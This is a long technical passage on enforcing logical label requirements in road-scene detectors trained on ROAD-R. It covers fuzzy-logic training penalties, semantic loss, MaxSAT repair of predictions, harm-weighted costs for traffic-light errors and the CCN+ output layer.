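A violation rate measured in Oxford may not hold elsewhere. Sudoku is a different problem from labelling roads, but it offers a rough comparison because its rules stay the same while the puzzles change. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite a neural solver, SATNet, that solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, the range it was trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. Its good results on familiar puzzles evidently did not mean that it had learned the rules.

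### Violations as a sign of wrong labels

If a requirement is true and a box really contains a road user, a violation proves that at least one label is wrong or missing, but not which one. Violating a false requirement, such as the ban on Red and Amber together, doesn't prove a labelling error.

The best evidence that violations help to find errors comes from human annotations. *ROAD-Waymo* adapted the ROAD-R list into 251 requirements before annotation began. Software then checked the annotators' work and sent every violation back to them for revision, and after four rounds none remained. The process led to corrections in 6,276 tubes, or about 12% of the dataset's 54,000 if none was counted twice. ROAD-R had lost one requirement to annotation errors, that nothing can move away from the camera car and towards it at once. *ROAD-Waymo* could keep it because its annotations were still unpublished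 and could be corrected.

This shows that professional annotators make many mistakes that a logical check can find. It doesn't show what share of their mistakes the check found, because a wrong label that is consistent with the other labels passes every round. Sudoku doesn't have this problem, because a full grid that obeys the rules and keeps the given digits is correct.

The ROAD-R clauses give some idea of what a check can miss. We can see this by starting with a box whose correct labels are Car, Move away and AV lane, and making one mistake at a time.

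| Mistake | Possible cases | Cases that cause a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One label is missing | 3 | 3 |
| One extra label | 38 | 18 |
| One label replaced by another of the same type | 38 | 8 |

The requirements catch every missing label and about half of the extra ones, but only about a fifth of the replacements. Of the nine wrong agents, only the two traffic lights cause a violation, so a detector could label the car a pedestrian or a bus unnoticed. None of the 11 wrong locations causes a violation. These shares count every possible mistake equally, but a real detector makes some far more often than others. Confusing a van with a car is common and passes the check, while confusing a car with a traffic light is presumably rare.

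Violations in a detector's output are an even weaker signal if more than 90% of boxes have one, because an engineer can't use them to pick out the boxes that deserve attention. Any practical use would first have to remove the empty boxes. No published study appears to have measured how well violations predict a detector's label errors. The existing ROAD-R annotations would allow such a study, which would match each returned box to an annotated one and compare the error rates of admissible and non-admissible predictions.

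## Penalising violations during training

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the annotations. One way to teach a network the requirements is to make violations raise the loss too. Giunchiglia and colleagues gave each clause a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which changes gradually with the scores, and penalised the shortfall from 1. Adding the number of violations to the loss wouldn't work, because that number changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so it usually can't be used to tell which way to move a score.

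### Turning a clause into a degree of truth

Fuzzy logic extends "and", "or" and "not" to values between 0 and 1. If a label has score a, its negation has the value 1 − a. Fuzzy logic computes "and" with a t-norm, which is any function T(a, b) that doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and satisfies T(a, 1) = a. All t-norms agree with ordinary "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they differ in between. The rule for "or" follows from the t-norm, because "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)".

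| T-norm | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |

Suppose a traffic light scores 0.7 for Red and 0.6 for Green. Then ¬Red has value 0.3 and ¬Green has value 0.4. The clause ¬Red ∨ ¬Green is true to degree 0.4 with the Gödel t-norm, 0.7 with Łukasiewicz and 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58 with the product.

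Giunchiglia and colleagues added up the shortfalls over all 243 requirements:

constrained loss = α × Σ (1 − t(rᵢ)),

where t(rᵢ) is the degree of truth of requirement i. They added this term to the detector's usual losses for boxes and labels. The weight α sets how much the requirements matter compared with the annotations, and they tried 1, 10 and 100.

### How the penalties move the scores

For the ban on Red with Green, the shortfall simplifies to a formula in the two scores, r and g. Its gradient shows how fast the penalty rises with each score, and training pushes each score down in proportion to that rate. The last column shows where the scores would end up if training moved them directly and no other loss acted on them.

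| T-norm | Penalty | Value at 0.7 and 0.6 | Gradient for Red | Gradient for Green | Final Red and Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(r, g) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(r + g − 1, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Product | rg | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.36 and 0 |

The Gödel penalty lowers only the Green score, which is the lower of the two. The product penalty lowers both scores, but lowers Green faster because Red is higher. If the light is green, both penalties reinforce the detector's mistake. The requirement only rules out Red and Green together, so annotations have to show which label is correct.

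When a rule forbids two labels from applying together, such as red and green for the same traffic light, the Łukasiewicz penalty lowers both scores equally and becomes zero once they sum to 1 or less. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 therefore receive no penalty, but both pass a threshold of 0.4, so the light is still labelled both red and green. For a rule of this kind, a penalty of zero rules out violations only at thresholds of 0.5 and above.

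Longer clauses have a similar problem at higher thresholds. Suppose a box has a score of 0.1 for each of the ten agent labels. The requirement that the box have an agent label is then fully true under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, because the scores sum to 1, even though the box gets no agent label at any threshold of 0.1 or higher. The requirement's degree of truth is 0.65 under the product t-norm and 0.1 under the Gödel t-norm, so penalties based on either of these would still push the scores up.

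### Small gains in accuracy, no clear drop in violations

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained their six detectors with each of the three penalties. The table gives f-mAP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5.

| Detector | No penalty | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.90 | 27.97 | 27.57 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 30.79 | 29.98 | 31.03 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.67 | 29.57 | 31.78 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.48 | 30.88 | 31.63 |
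| RCN | 29.64 | 30.31 | 30.24 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.54 | 28.91 | 28.47 |

The average gain is 0.7 points for Łukasiewicz, 0.2 for the product and almost nothing for Gödel. At the stricter cut-off of 0.75, Łukasiewicz gains 0.2 points on average and the product 0.3, while Gödel makes no difference. Across both cut-offs, 22 of the 36 results are better than the detector without a penalty, 13 are worse and one is the same.

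Even these gains are probably overstated. Each penalised result is the best of three values of α, whereas the detector without a penalty has only one result, and the table has no error bars. If f-mAP varied between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of half a point, picking the best of three runs would add about 0.4 points on average, even if the penalty had no effect.

A separate rerun suggests that chance does matter this much. For the master's thesis *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, Packo (2024) trained RCGRU with the Łukasiewicz penalty on 15 videos and tested it on three. The f-mAP was 33.03 without the penalty, 33.86 with α = 1, 32.73 with α = 5 and 32.55 with α = 10. Giunchiglia and colleagues had got their best RCGRU result with α = 10. Packo also tried a faster approach, adding the penalty for five extra passes through the data after normal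 training. This took about five hours instead of 30, but all three weights lowered accuracy slightly.

Giunchiglia and colleagues found no significant reduction in the number of predictions with violations when they used the penalty. Packo, who left out boxes without any labels, did not find one either. The share of the remaining boxes with a violation was lowest at thresholds of about 0.3 and 0.4, and at almost every threshold it was lower without the penalty. *T-norm Selection for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving with Logical Constraints*, however, reports a reduction.

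One possible reason for the disappointing results is that every annotated box already satisfies all 243 requirements. A network that reproduced the annotations perfectly would have zero penalty, so with plenty of labelled video the penalty adds little new information. The penalty may also conflict with the ordinary loss on boxes that contain no road user. The software from Stoian and colleagues, a later version of the code used in the 2022 test, averages the penalty over all the preset boxes in a frame. Most of these are empty, so the ordinary loss pushes all their label scores towards zero. But under the requirements every box must have an agent and a location, so the penalty pushes some of those scores up. Leaving the empty boxes out of the penalty would be an easy way to test this second explanation.

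### Fitting 243 requirements into memory

The straightforward way to compute the constrained loss needs more memory than most graphics cards have. It builds an array with one entry for every combination of box, requirement and label. For one eight-frame clip, with 67,000 preset boxes per frame, 243 requirements and 41 labels, the array holds about 5.3 billion numbers, or 20 GiB at four bytes each. The calculation needs five such arrays, about 100 GiB in total. On a card with 24 GiB, Stoian and colleagues could fit at most 40 requirements this way.

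Nearly all of those entries are zeros, because the average requirement mentions fewer than three of the 41 labels. Stoian and colleagues therefore keep only a table with one degree of truth for each box and requirement, all starting at 0. The program goes through the labels one at a time and updates only the requirements that mention the current label. For our traffic light with the Gödel t-norm, ¬Red raises the clause from 0 to 0.3, and ¬Green then raises it to 0.4. The order of the labels doesn't affect the result of "or". This table is 41 times smaller than the full array, and training with all 243 requirements fits in under 25 GiB.

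### Training with fewer labels

The requirements should help more when the model has fewer annotations to learn from. Stoian and colleagues tested this by training RCGRU on different shares of the labelled data, with a penalty weight of 10. They measured f-mAP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5 on the three validation videos.

| Penalty | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
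| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

The largest gain is almost four points, with the Gödel penalty and 20% of the labels. That detector comes within a point of the one trained without a penalty on 50% of the labels. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz penalty improves on the detector trained without a penalty, by one point.

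Differences of about a point are hard to interpret here too. Without a penalty, the detector did slightly better with 75% of the labels than with all of them. Each figure also comes from the best pass through the training data, chosen on the same videos used for scoring. With all the labels, the Łukasiewicz penalty and a weight of 10, Stoian and colleagues gained 1.03 points, but Packo lost 0.48 with the same type of detector, t-norm and weight. The gains with 10% and 20% of the labels are better evidence because they are larger and appear with two different t-norms.

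The constrained loss can also use unannotated video, since it needs only the detector's scores. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) lists this among the main advantages of such losses. Stoian and colleagues trained on labelled video making up 10% of the data and added an equal amount of unlabelled video. Losses of this kind can't guarantee that the outputs satisfy the requirements.

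| Penalty | Labelled video only | With unlabelled video | With unlabelled video and a warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 26.34 | 26.38 | 26.76 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 25.48 | 26.75 |
| Product | 24.53 | 25.79 | 27.24 |

During the warm-up, the network learns from labelled video alone, with the penalty switched off. This may help because the gradients of the Gödel and product penalties reinforce whichever label already has the higher score, and early in training the higher-scoring label is close to arbitrary.

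After the warm-up, training with the product penalty gave a slightly higher f-mAP than labelling the extra 10% and training without a penalty (26.81). Labelling the extra 10% and also using the Gödel penalty gave a much higher f-mAP of 30.76, so the requirements were no substitute for annotations.

### The 2023 challenge

The ROAD-R organisers divided the 22 videos into 15 for training, three for validation and four for testing, and kept the test annotations private for a public challenge in 2023. Packo describes the methods of three winning teams:

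- YQQL used YOLOv8 to find the road users and a separate video network to label their actions and locations. It then lowered the scores of actions that violated requirements.
- MWIT, the team of Moriyama and colleagues, added the constrained loss to a version of YOLOv8 that allows several labels per box. It also trained two further networks to refine the scores, applying the constrained loss to unlabelled video.
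- PCIE-LR combined the outputs of six baseline detectors with those of a Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector.

Only MWIT used the requirements in training, so a team could evidently do well without a constrained loss. Because the teams also used different detectors, it is impossible to tell from the challenge how much the loss contributed. In their own comparison, Moriyama and colleagues found that the loss greatly improved every metric they measured.

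### Semantic loss and the weighted model count

All three t-norm penalties, like the number of violations, depend on how the requirements are phrased. The car wrongly labelled Red violates three clauses, two of them redundant. If Red scores 0.5, the car's correct labels score 1 and all other labels score 0, each of the three clauses has a shortfall of 0.5 with any of the t-norms, so the wrong label adds 1.5 to the sum. Without the redundant clauses, it would add 0.5.

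Semantic loss avoids this problem by treating the whole list as one formula. It uses each score as the probability that the label is true and calculates the probability that all the requirements hold. This probability is called the weighted model count because it adds up the combinations of labels that meet the requirements, each weighted by its probability. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this count, which is 0 when the requirements are certain to hold and grows without limit as their probability approaches 0.

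For example, a box that must be exactly one of pedestrian or cyclist might score 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.6 for cyclist. If the labels are independent, the four combinations have the following probabilities.

| Combination | Probability | Admissible |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | yes |
| Cyclist only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | yes |
| Both | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | no |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | no |

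The weighted model count is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78.

For a single clause, the product t-norm gives a degree of truth equal to the weighted model count, assuming independent labels. The two differ when clauses share labels. Here, the requirement to have an agent is true to degree 0.88 and the ban on having both to degree 0.58. Their product is 0.51, but the weighted model count is 0.46, because the two clauses are not independent.

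### The dispute over independent labels

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. If glare hides which lamp is lit, a sensible belief would be a 50% chance of red, a 50% chance of green and no chance of both. Two independent scores can't express this, because if both are 0.5, the probability of red and green together is 0.25. The semantic loss falls to zero only if one of the scores does, so training pushes the network to become certain, without any evidence, that a particular lamp is off.

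Van Krieken and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the network treats labels as independent, the semantic loss reaches its minimum only when the network is certain about enough labels to guarantee that the requirements hold, whatever the other labels are. A network that assigns a probability to every combination of labels doesn't have this limitation, but it would need 2⁴¹ probabilities for ROAD-R if it listed them one by one.

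Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the lack of negative examples, which are inputs known to break the rule. They represented each traffic light by two images of handwritten digits, with a 1 for a lit lamp and a 0 for an unlit one. They labelled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule, and included pairs that broke it. Two networks with independent outputs, one for each lamp, learned to read the digits correctly. When the researchers removed the pairs that broke the rule, the networks always predicted that both lamps were off.

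This remedy isn't available for road scenes, because a true requirement holds in all of them and there is no footage of a light that breaks it. However, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also point out that the argument against independence does not directly apply when the semantic loss only supplements an ordinary loss. Detectors would normally use it this way, and annotations can then identify which lamp is lit.

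van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the digit experiment was too easy, because only the correct reading of the digits fits the training data. They used a task in which the network learns only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 fits this information just as well. All 20 of their networks with independent outputs learned to say whether the digits differed, but 11 had confidently swapped the digits. A network that gave a probability to each pair of digits could instead divide its belief equally between the two readings, though it needed a different loss to learn to do so.

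Suppose a van partly blocks a self-driving car's view, hiding the lower half of someone who is either riding a bicycle or pushing one. The labels Cyclist and Push object may each deserve a score of 0.5, but treating the scores as independent gives a probability of 0.25 to a cyclist who is pushing something, a combination the requirements forbid. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) is one attempt to train networks without this independence assumption.

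For road-scene detectors, the objection is strongest for unlabelled video, where the requirements provide the only direct feedback. It applies less to the Łukasiewicz penalty, which is already zero when Red and Green both score 0.5 and so doesn't force the network to favour one over the other. But for the same reason, the penalty leaves violations in place at thresholds below 0.5.

### Approximating the count

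ROAD-R has almost five million admissible combinations, and training would have to recalculate their total probability for every box at every step. Programs avoid listing the combinations by compiling the formula into an arithmetic circuit, a reusable sequence of additions and multiplications. The earlier hand count avoided listing them in a similar way, by multiplying location sets by action sets. But for some formulas the circuit is too large to build.

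Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen describe one solution in AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026). Their program stops compiling early and keeps two partial circuits. One gives a lower bound by adding up the admissible combinations found so far, and the other gives an upper bound by subtracting the inadmissible ones from 1. If the program has found only "Pedestrian only" and "Both" in the pedestrian and cyclist example, the count must lie between 0.28 and 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The true value is 0.46.

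A lower bound on its own can push training in the wrong direction. In this example, raising the score for Pedestrian increases the partial sum, so training would raise that score. But the full count increases when the score falls, because "Both" is the most likely combination. Using the two circuits together limits the error in the gradient, although its direction can still be wrong. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen use ROAD-R to explain the problem but tested their method on Bayesian networks, a type of probability model, so its value for detectors is unproven.

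*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) proposes APRICOT, which approximates each part of the formula as a chain of small matrices and compresses the result as it combines the parts. The error in the weighted model count is at most ε, where ε is the square root of the summed squared differences between the approximate and true tables of admissible combinations.

A method that needs less computation is to calculate the probability of each clause separately and multiply the results, but this can be very inaccurate. For example, a 9 × 9 Sudoku grid has 810 pairs of cells that must differ. If every digit is random, each pair differs with probability 8/9, and multiplying these probabilities implies about 7 × 10³⁵ valid grids. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹.

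Even so, networks trained with the low-compute method learned to recognise the digits in Sudoku puzzles about as well as those trained with APRICOT, with close to 99% accuracy. They did much worse on long additions and on counting distinct objects. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* suggests that this is because those tasks need intermediate values, such as the digit carried from one column to the next, that must be consistent across different parts of the formula. ROAD-R's clauses refer directly to the labels, without intermediate values, so the low-compute method may be good enough for training on them.

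### Enforcing the requirements at prediction time

Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, applied the requirements after training instead. They trained DETR, a detector that outputs a short list of boxes, on 15 ROAD-R videos without penalising violations. Their system, NeuPSL, then started from DETR's scores and searched for labels that satisfied every requirement.

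On the three test videos, the share of frames without a violation rose from 27.5% to 100%, as the method guarantees. F1 barely changed, from 0.457 to 0.461. Dickens and colleagues ran the experiment only once and don't claim that NeuPSL improves accuracy.

The 27.5% understates how many boxes are admissible, because a single bad box makes the whole frame fail. If each frame had five boxes and each box failed independently, about 77% of boxes would be admissible, compared with fewer than 10% in the 2022 test. Much of the difference could arise because DETR outputs fewer boxes, which leaves fewer empty ones to count as violations.

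## Repairing a detector's labels after prediction

A program that corrects a detector's labels after prediction can guarantee that they meet the requirements, which a training penalty cannot do. Giunchiglia and colleagues call such a correction a constrained output. It needs the detector's scores but not its weights, code or training data, so it suits a company that cannot alter its detector, perhaps because a supplier built it. The company can also change the list of requirements without retraining. The 2023 challenge made compliance with the requirements its second task, according to NeurIPS's *ROAD-R 2023* (2023).

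There is usually more than one way to repair a prediction. Suppose the box around a traffic light scores 0.9 for AV traffic light, 0.7 for Red, 0.6 for Green and near zero for everything else. At a threshold of 0.5, the box is labelled both red and green. Deleting either colour makes the prediction admissible. So does deleting both, because ROAD-R doesn't require a light to have a colour. Relabelling the box as a stationary car in the AV lane would also satisfy every requirement, but it would discard everything the detector found. The aim is therefore to find the admissible prediction closest to the detector's output.

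### Hard and soft clauses

This search is a case of maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. An ordinary satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for any combination of labels that satisfies all the clauses, while a MaxSAT solver looks for the best combination. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2023* (Martins, Berg and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up used in an annual solver competition, where hard clauses must hold but soft clauses may fail. Each soft clause has a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of the soft clauses that fail.

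Repair treats the 243 requirements as hard clauses and the detector's prediction as 41 soft clauses, each containing one label or its negation. For our traffic light, the soft clauses are AV traffic light, Red, Green and the negations of the other 38 labels. A soft clause fails when the repair changes its label, so its weight is the penalty for that change. If every change has a penalty of 1, the main options are as follows.

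| Labels after repair | Changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AV traffic light, Green | Delete Red | 1 |
| AV traffic light, Red | Delete Green | 1 |
| AV traffic light | Delete both | 2 |

The first two options tie, and the solver may return either. Its internal workings then determine whether the light is labelled red or green.

The repair also has to change the scores, because f-mAP depends on them. Giunchiglia and colleagues move the score of a changed label to 0.001 beyond the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, if the solver deletes Red, Red's score falls from 0.7 to 0.499, while Green's stays at 0.6. The guarantee therefore covers only the threshold used for the repair. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 afterwards would label the light both red and green again.

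### A hard problem that takes a millisecond

Finding the nearest admissible prediction is hard in general. In *DISTANCE-SAT*, Bailleux and Marquis (1999) studied whether a formula has a solution that differs from a given starting point in at most d places. A program can easily check a proposed solution by counting the changes and going through the clauses, but finding one can be much harder. If d is as large as the number of labels, any admissible prediction will do, and the question becomes whether all the clauses can hold at once. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size.

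How hard the search is depends on the kinds of clause involved, and *Minimal Distance of Propositional Models* (Behrisch, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) classifies the cases in full. Bans on pairs of labels are enough to make the search hard. If all the clauses are bans, a program can always reach an admissible prediction by deleting every label, but finding the fewest labels to delete is hard. If each label is a point and each ban is a line between two points, the task is to remove as few points as possible so that no line keeps both its ends. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

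These results describe how the work can grow with the number of labels, but ROAD-R has only 41. There are 41 single changes, 820 pairs and 10,660 triples, so a program could try every repair of up to three changes in 11,521 checks. Modern solvers search much more efficiently. Giunchiglia and colleagues used one, MaxHS, that took at most about a millisecond per prediction.

That is fast enough for a few boxes. The Oxford videos run at about 12 frames a second, which leaves 83 milliseconds for each frame. If a low agentness cut-off kept 67 boxes per frame, repairing them one after another could take most of that time. For comparison, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) reports 2.46 milliseconds per frame for the logic solver in a driving planner, though that solver handles a different problem.

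### Three prices for a change

Giunchiglia and colleagues compared three rules for setting the weights:

- **Unit cost:** every change costs 1.
- **AP:** changing a label costs its average precision, so the repair prefers to overrule the detector on labels it generally handles badly.
- **AP × confidence:** the average precision is multiplied by the label's score if the detector predicted it, or by 1 minus the score if it didn't.

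Suppose the detector's average precision is 0.4 for Red and 0.5 for Green. These are illustrative values.

| Cost rule | Deleting Red | Deleting Green | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| AP | 0.4 | 0.5 | Green |
| AP × confidence | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | Green |

Both weighted rules output a green light, although the detector gave red the higher score. The margin is small. If the average precision for Red were 0.43, the penalty for deleting the Red label under the third rule would be 0.301, and the output would be a red light.

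Average precision is an odd basis for this decision because it summarises performance over whole videos and gives little information about whether this particular light is red. If the two scores were accurate and independent probabilities, the probability of red alone would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and that of green alone 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so red would be the better guess.

### What repair does to accuracy

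The table gives f-mAP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5 for the six detectors, trained without a penalty.

| Detector | No repair | Unit cost | AP | AP × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.67 | 27.69 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 30.15 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 30.78 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 30.51 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 29.39 | 29.80 | 29.82 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.86 |

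Unit costs lowered f-mAP for every detector, by 0.26 points on average. They also lowered it for every detector at the stricter cut-off of 0.75. The weighted rules never lowered it, but their largest gain was 0.18 points. Each score after repair is the best result from nine thresholds, and this selection could explain gains this small. The losses from unit costs are more convincing because they appeared despite the same selection.

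Boxes with no labels may explain the losses. Adding a traffic light label alone makes such a box admissible, because a traffic light needs neither a location nor an action. Any other agent needs both, so the repair would take three changes. When all changes count equally, the repair therefore turns every unlabelled box into a traffic light. The new label's score is just above the threshold, so the box also ranks ahead of any real traffic light that scored below the threshold. Losing five points of average precision on each of the two traffic light labels would lower the mean over all 41 labels by 0.24 points, which is close to the observed loss.

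The weighted rules may only hide this problem. They give a small penalty for adding labels with a low average precision, and one of Singh and colleagues' results for motorbikes was 0.3%. Turning an empty box into a motorbike, with an action and a location that the detector also handles badly, could easily carry a smaller penalty than turning it into a traffic light. The f-mAP would barely fall, because the average precision for those labels is already near zero, but the planning software would receive motorbikes that don't exist. This is a conjecture, because Giunchiglia and colleagues do not report which labels their repairs changed. Using Moriyama and colleagues' filter to remove boxes without an agent label before the repair would avoid the problem.

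The same bias can affect the labels of real people. Suppose a pedestrian on the right pavement has no action above the threshold. Move away scores 0.35 with an average precision of 0.5, and Push object scores 0.02 with an average precision of 0.2. Under AP × confidence, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 for adding Move away and 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 for adding Push object. Of the two, the repair would add Push object, although the detector found almost no evidence for it.

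### Combining repair with the constrained loss

Giunchiglia and colleagues also used AP × confidence to repair the outputs of detectors trained with the t-norm penalties. RCGRU with the Łukasiewicz penalty gave the best results of all.

| RCGRU | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.78 | 15.98 |
| Repair only | 30.78 | 16.03 |
| Penalty only | 31.78 | 17.26 |
| Both | 31.81 | 17.27 |

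Almost all of the improvement comes from the penalty. Repair adds 0.03 points at the looser cut-off and 0.01 at the stricter one. The best results at the two cut-offs also use different repair thresholds, 0.5 and 0.6. Across the 36 combinations of six detectors, three penalties and two cut-offs, adding repair raised f-mAP in 32 and lowered it in two. Most of these changes were a few hundredths of a point.

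Repair is therefore useful because it makes the labels comply with the requirements. With AP × confidence, it removes every violation with almost no loss of accuracy, as Dickens and colleagues' system did.

### Larger gains on synthetic data

Repair looks more useful in a recent test on artificial data. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) trained small networks to predict 15 yes-or-no outputs from 10 numbers. Randomly generated three-item clauses limited which outputs could occur together. A MaxSAT solver then replaced each prediction that broke a clause with the allowed one that changed the fewest outputs. With twice as many clauses as outputs, accuracy rose by 3.9%. Repair also did better than a correction layer inside the network. It helped most when training data was scarce, with a gain of 6.1% for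 400 examples but only 1.7% for 16,000.

Two features of the test favoured repair. Buleshnyi and colleagues had made the correct answers admissible by replacing each inadmissible one with its nearest admissible neighbour, which is also how the repair changes predictions. They also counted a prediction as accurate only if all 15 outputs were right. Because every correct answer was admissible, an inadmissible prediction already counted as wrong, so repairing it could not lower the score. Repair can lower the score on ROAD-R, because f-mAP assesses each label separately and a repair may delete a correct one.

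A network that predicted the outputs one at a time, basing each on the earlier ones, did better than repair even though it was never given the clauses. Its accuracy rose by 7.5% with twice as many clauses as outputs, and only 1.1% of its predictions violated a clause. Unlike repair, it doesn't guarantee that predictions satisfy the clauses, but Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest using the two together.

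### Pricing the more dangerous mistake

None of the three cost rules depends on which mistake is more dangerous. Deleting Red when our light is red could send the car into crossing traffic, whereas deleting Green when it is green makes the car stop unnecessarily.

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, count these errors separately, as false-go and false-stop, and regard false-go as more serious. Two of the networks they tested had the same overall score of 0.855, but one wrongly gave permission to go 27% of the time when the signal meant stop, and the other 22%. The safer network made more false stops, 4.1% against 3.0%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise suggests that a safety case could include a separate claim about how often the detector mistakes red for green.

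The simplest way to account for harm in the repair is to multiply the penalty for deleting Red by some factor. In our example, any factor above 1.07 makes the solver delete Green instead. But the harm of losing a label depends on what replaces it. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) therefore uses a table of penalties for each pair of true and perceived traffic signs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades such pairs by severity. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign poses no safety risk, while reading a limit of 30 as 80 may lead to a serious accident.

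A MaxSAT solver could use such a table by adding soft clauses. Suppose that reporting a red light as green costs 10, that the opposite error costs 1, and that our light has a 60% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being green. A soft clause against Green gets a weight of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and one against Red gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Adding these weights to the earlier costs gives the following totals.

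| Report | Cost of changes | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.28 | 6 | 6.28 |
| Red | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| No colour | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

The solver no longer reports green, but it now omits the colour. Whether that is safe depends on the software that receives the labels. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that a car with the expected locations of traffic lights could treat a missing light as red. But Zou and colleagues' benchmark allows travel in any direction without an associated signal. A harm-weighted repair would therefore also need a penalty for omitting the colour, or a requirement that every working light have one.

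This caution leads to more mistakes overall. Among 1,000 lights like ours but with the scores swapped, about 390 would be red and 610 green. Calling them all green would produce 390 errors, each of which might cause a crash, while calling them all red would produce 610 needless stops. If a missed red light counts as 10 times as harmful as a needless stop, calling them all red cuts the total harm from 3,900 to 610, even though it raises the number of errors by more than half. It could also lower the f-mAP, and a car that stops suddenly at a green light risks being hit from behind.

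*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an example of this trade-off in robot navigation. Weighting errors by their consequences raised the share of severe failures detected from 85.1% to 98.5%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 14.3% to 33.3%.

The system could instead account for harm later, when the car decides what to do. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) takes scores from an unmodified detector and assigns a very large penalty to carrying on when a hazard is close ahead. This keeps the estimate of what is on the road separate from the judgement of how bad each mistake would be, but the planning software needs the original scores. In our example, the repair lowers Red's score from 0.7 to 0.499, and unless the software has kept the original score, nothing in the planner's input shows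 that red was the more likely colour.

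## Building requirements into the network's output layer

A MaxSAT repair takes place outside the network, so the network learns nothing from the corrections. An output layer can instead change the detector's scores within the network to make the labels satisfy every requirement. Because the layer uses only operations that have gradients, training can pass errors back through it to the network's weights. The three layers described below are CCN+, the semantic probabilistic layer and CASPER.

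### CCN+: one score at a time

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer that accepts any requirements in propositional logic. *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, 2022) describes an earlier version that could only add labels. Its rules had the form "if these labels apply and those don't, this one applies too", so it could not have enforced the 214 ROAD-R requirements that ban a pair of labels. CCN+ can enforce them because it can also lower a label's score.

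CCN+ goes through the labels one by one in a fixed order. The scores it has already settled determine an interval for the next score. It changes a score only if it falls outside its interval, in which case it moves the score to the nearest end. The examples here calculate the intervals with Gödel fuzzy logic.

For the traffic light that scores 0.7 for Red and 0.6 for Green, the result depends on which colour comes first. If Red comes first, it keeps its score, and the ban on having both colours limits Green to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If Green comes first, the ban limits Red to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

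| Order | Red | Green | Colour at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.7 | 0.6 | Both |
| Red first | 0.7 | 0.3 | Red |
| Green first | 0.4 | 0.6 | Green |

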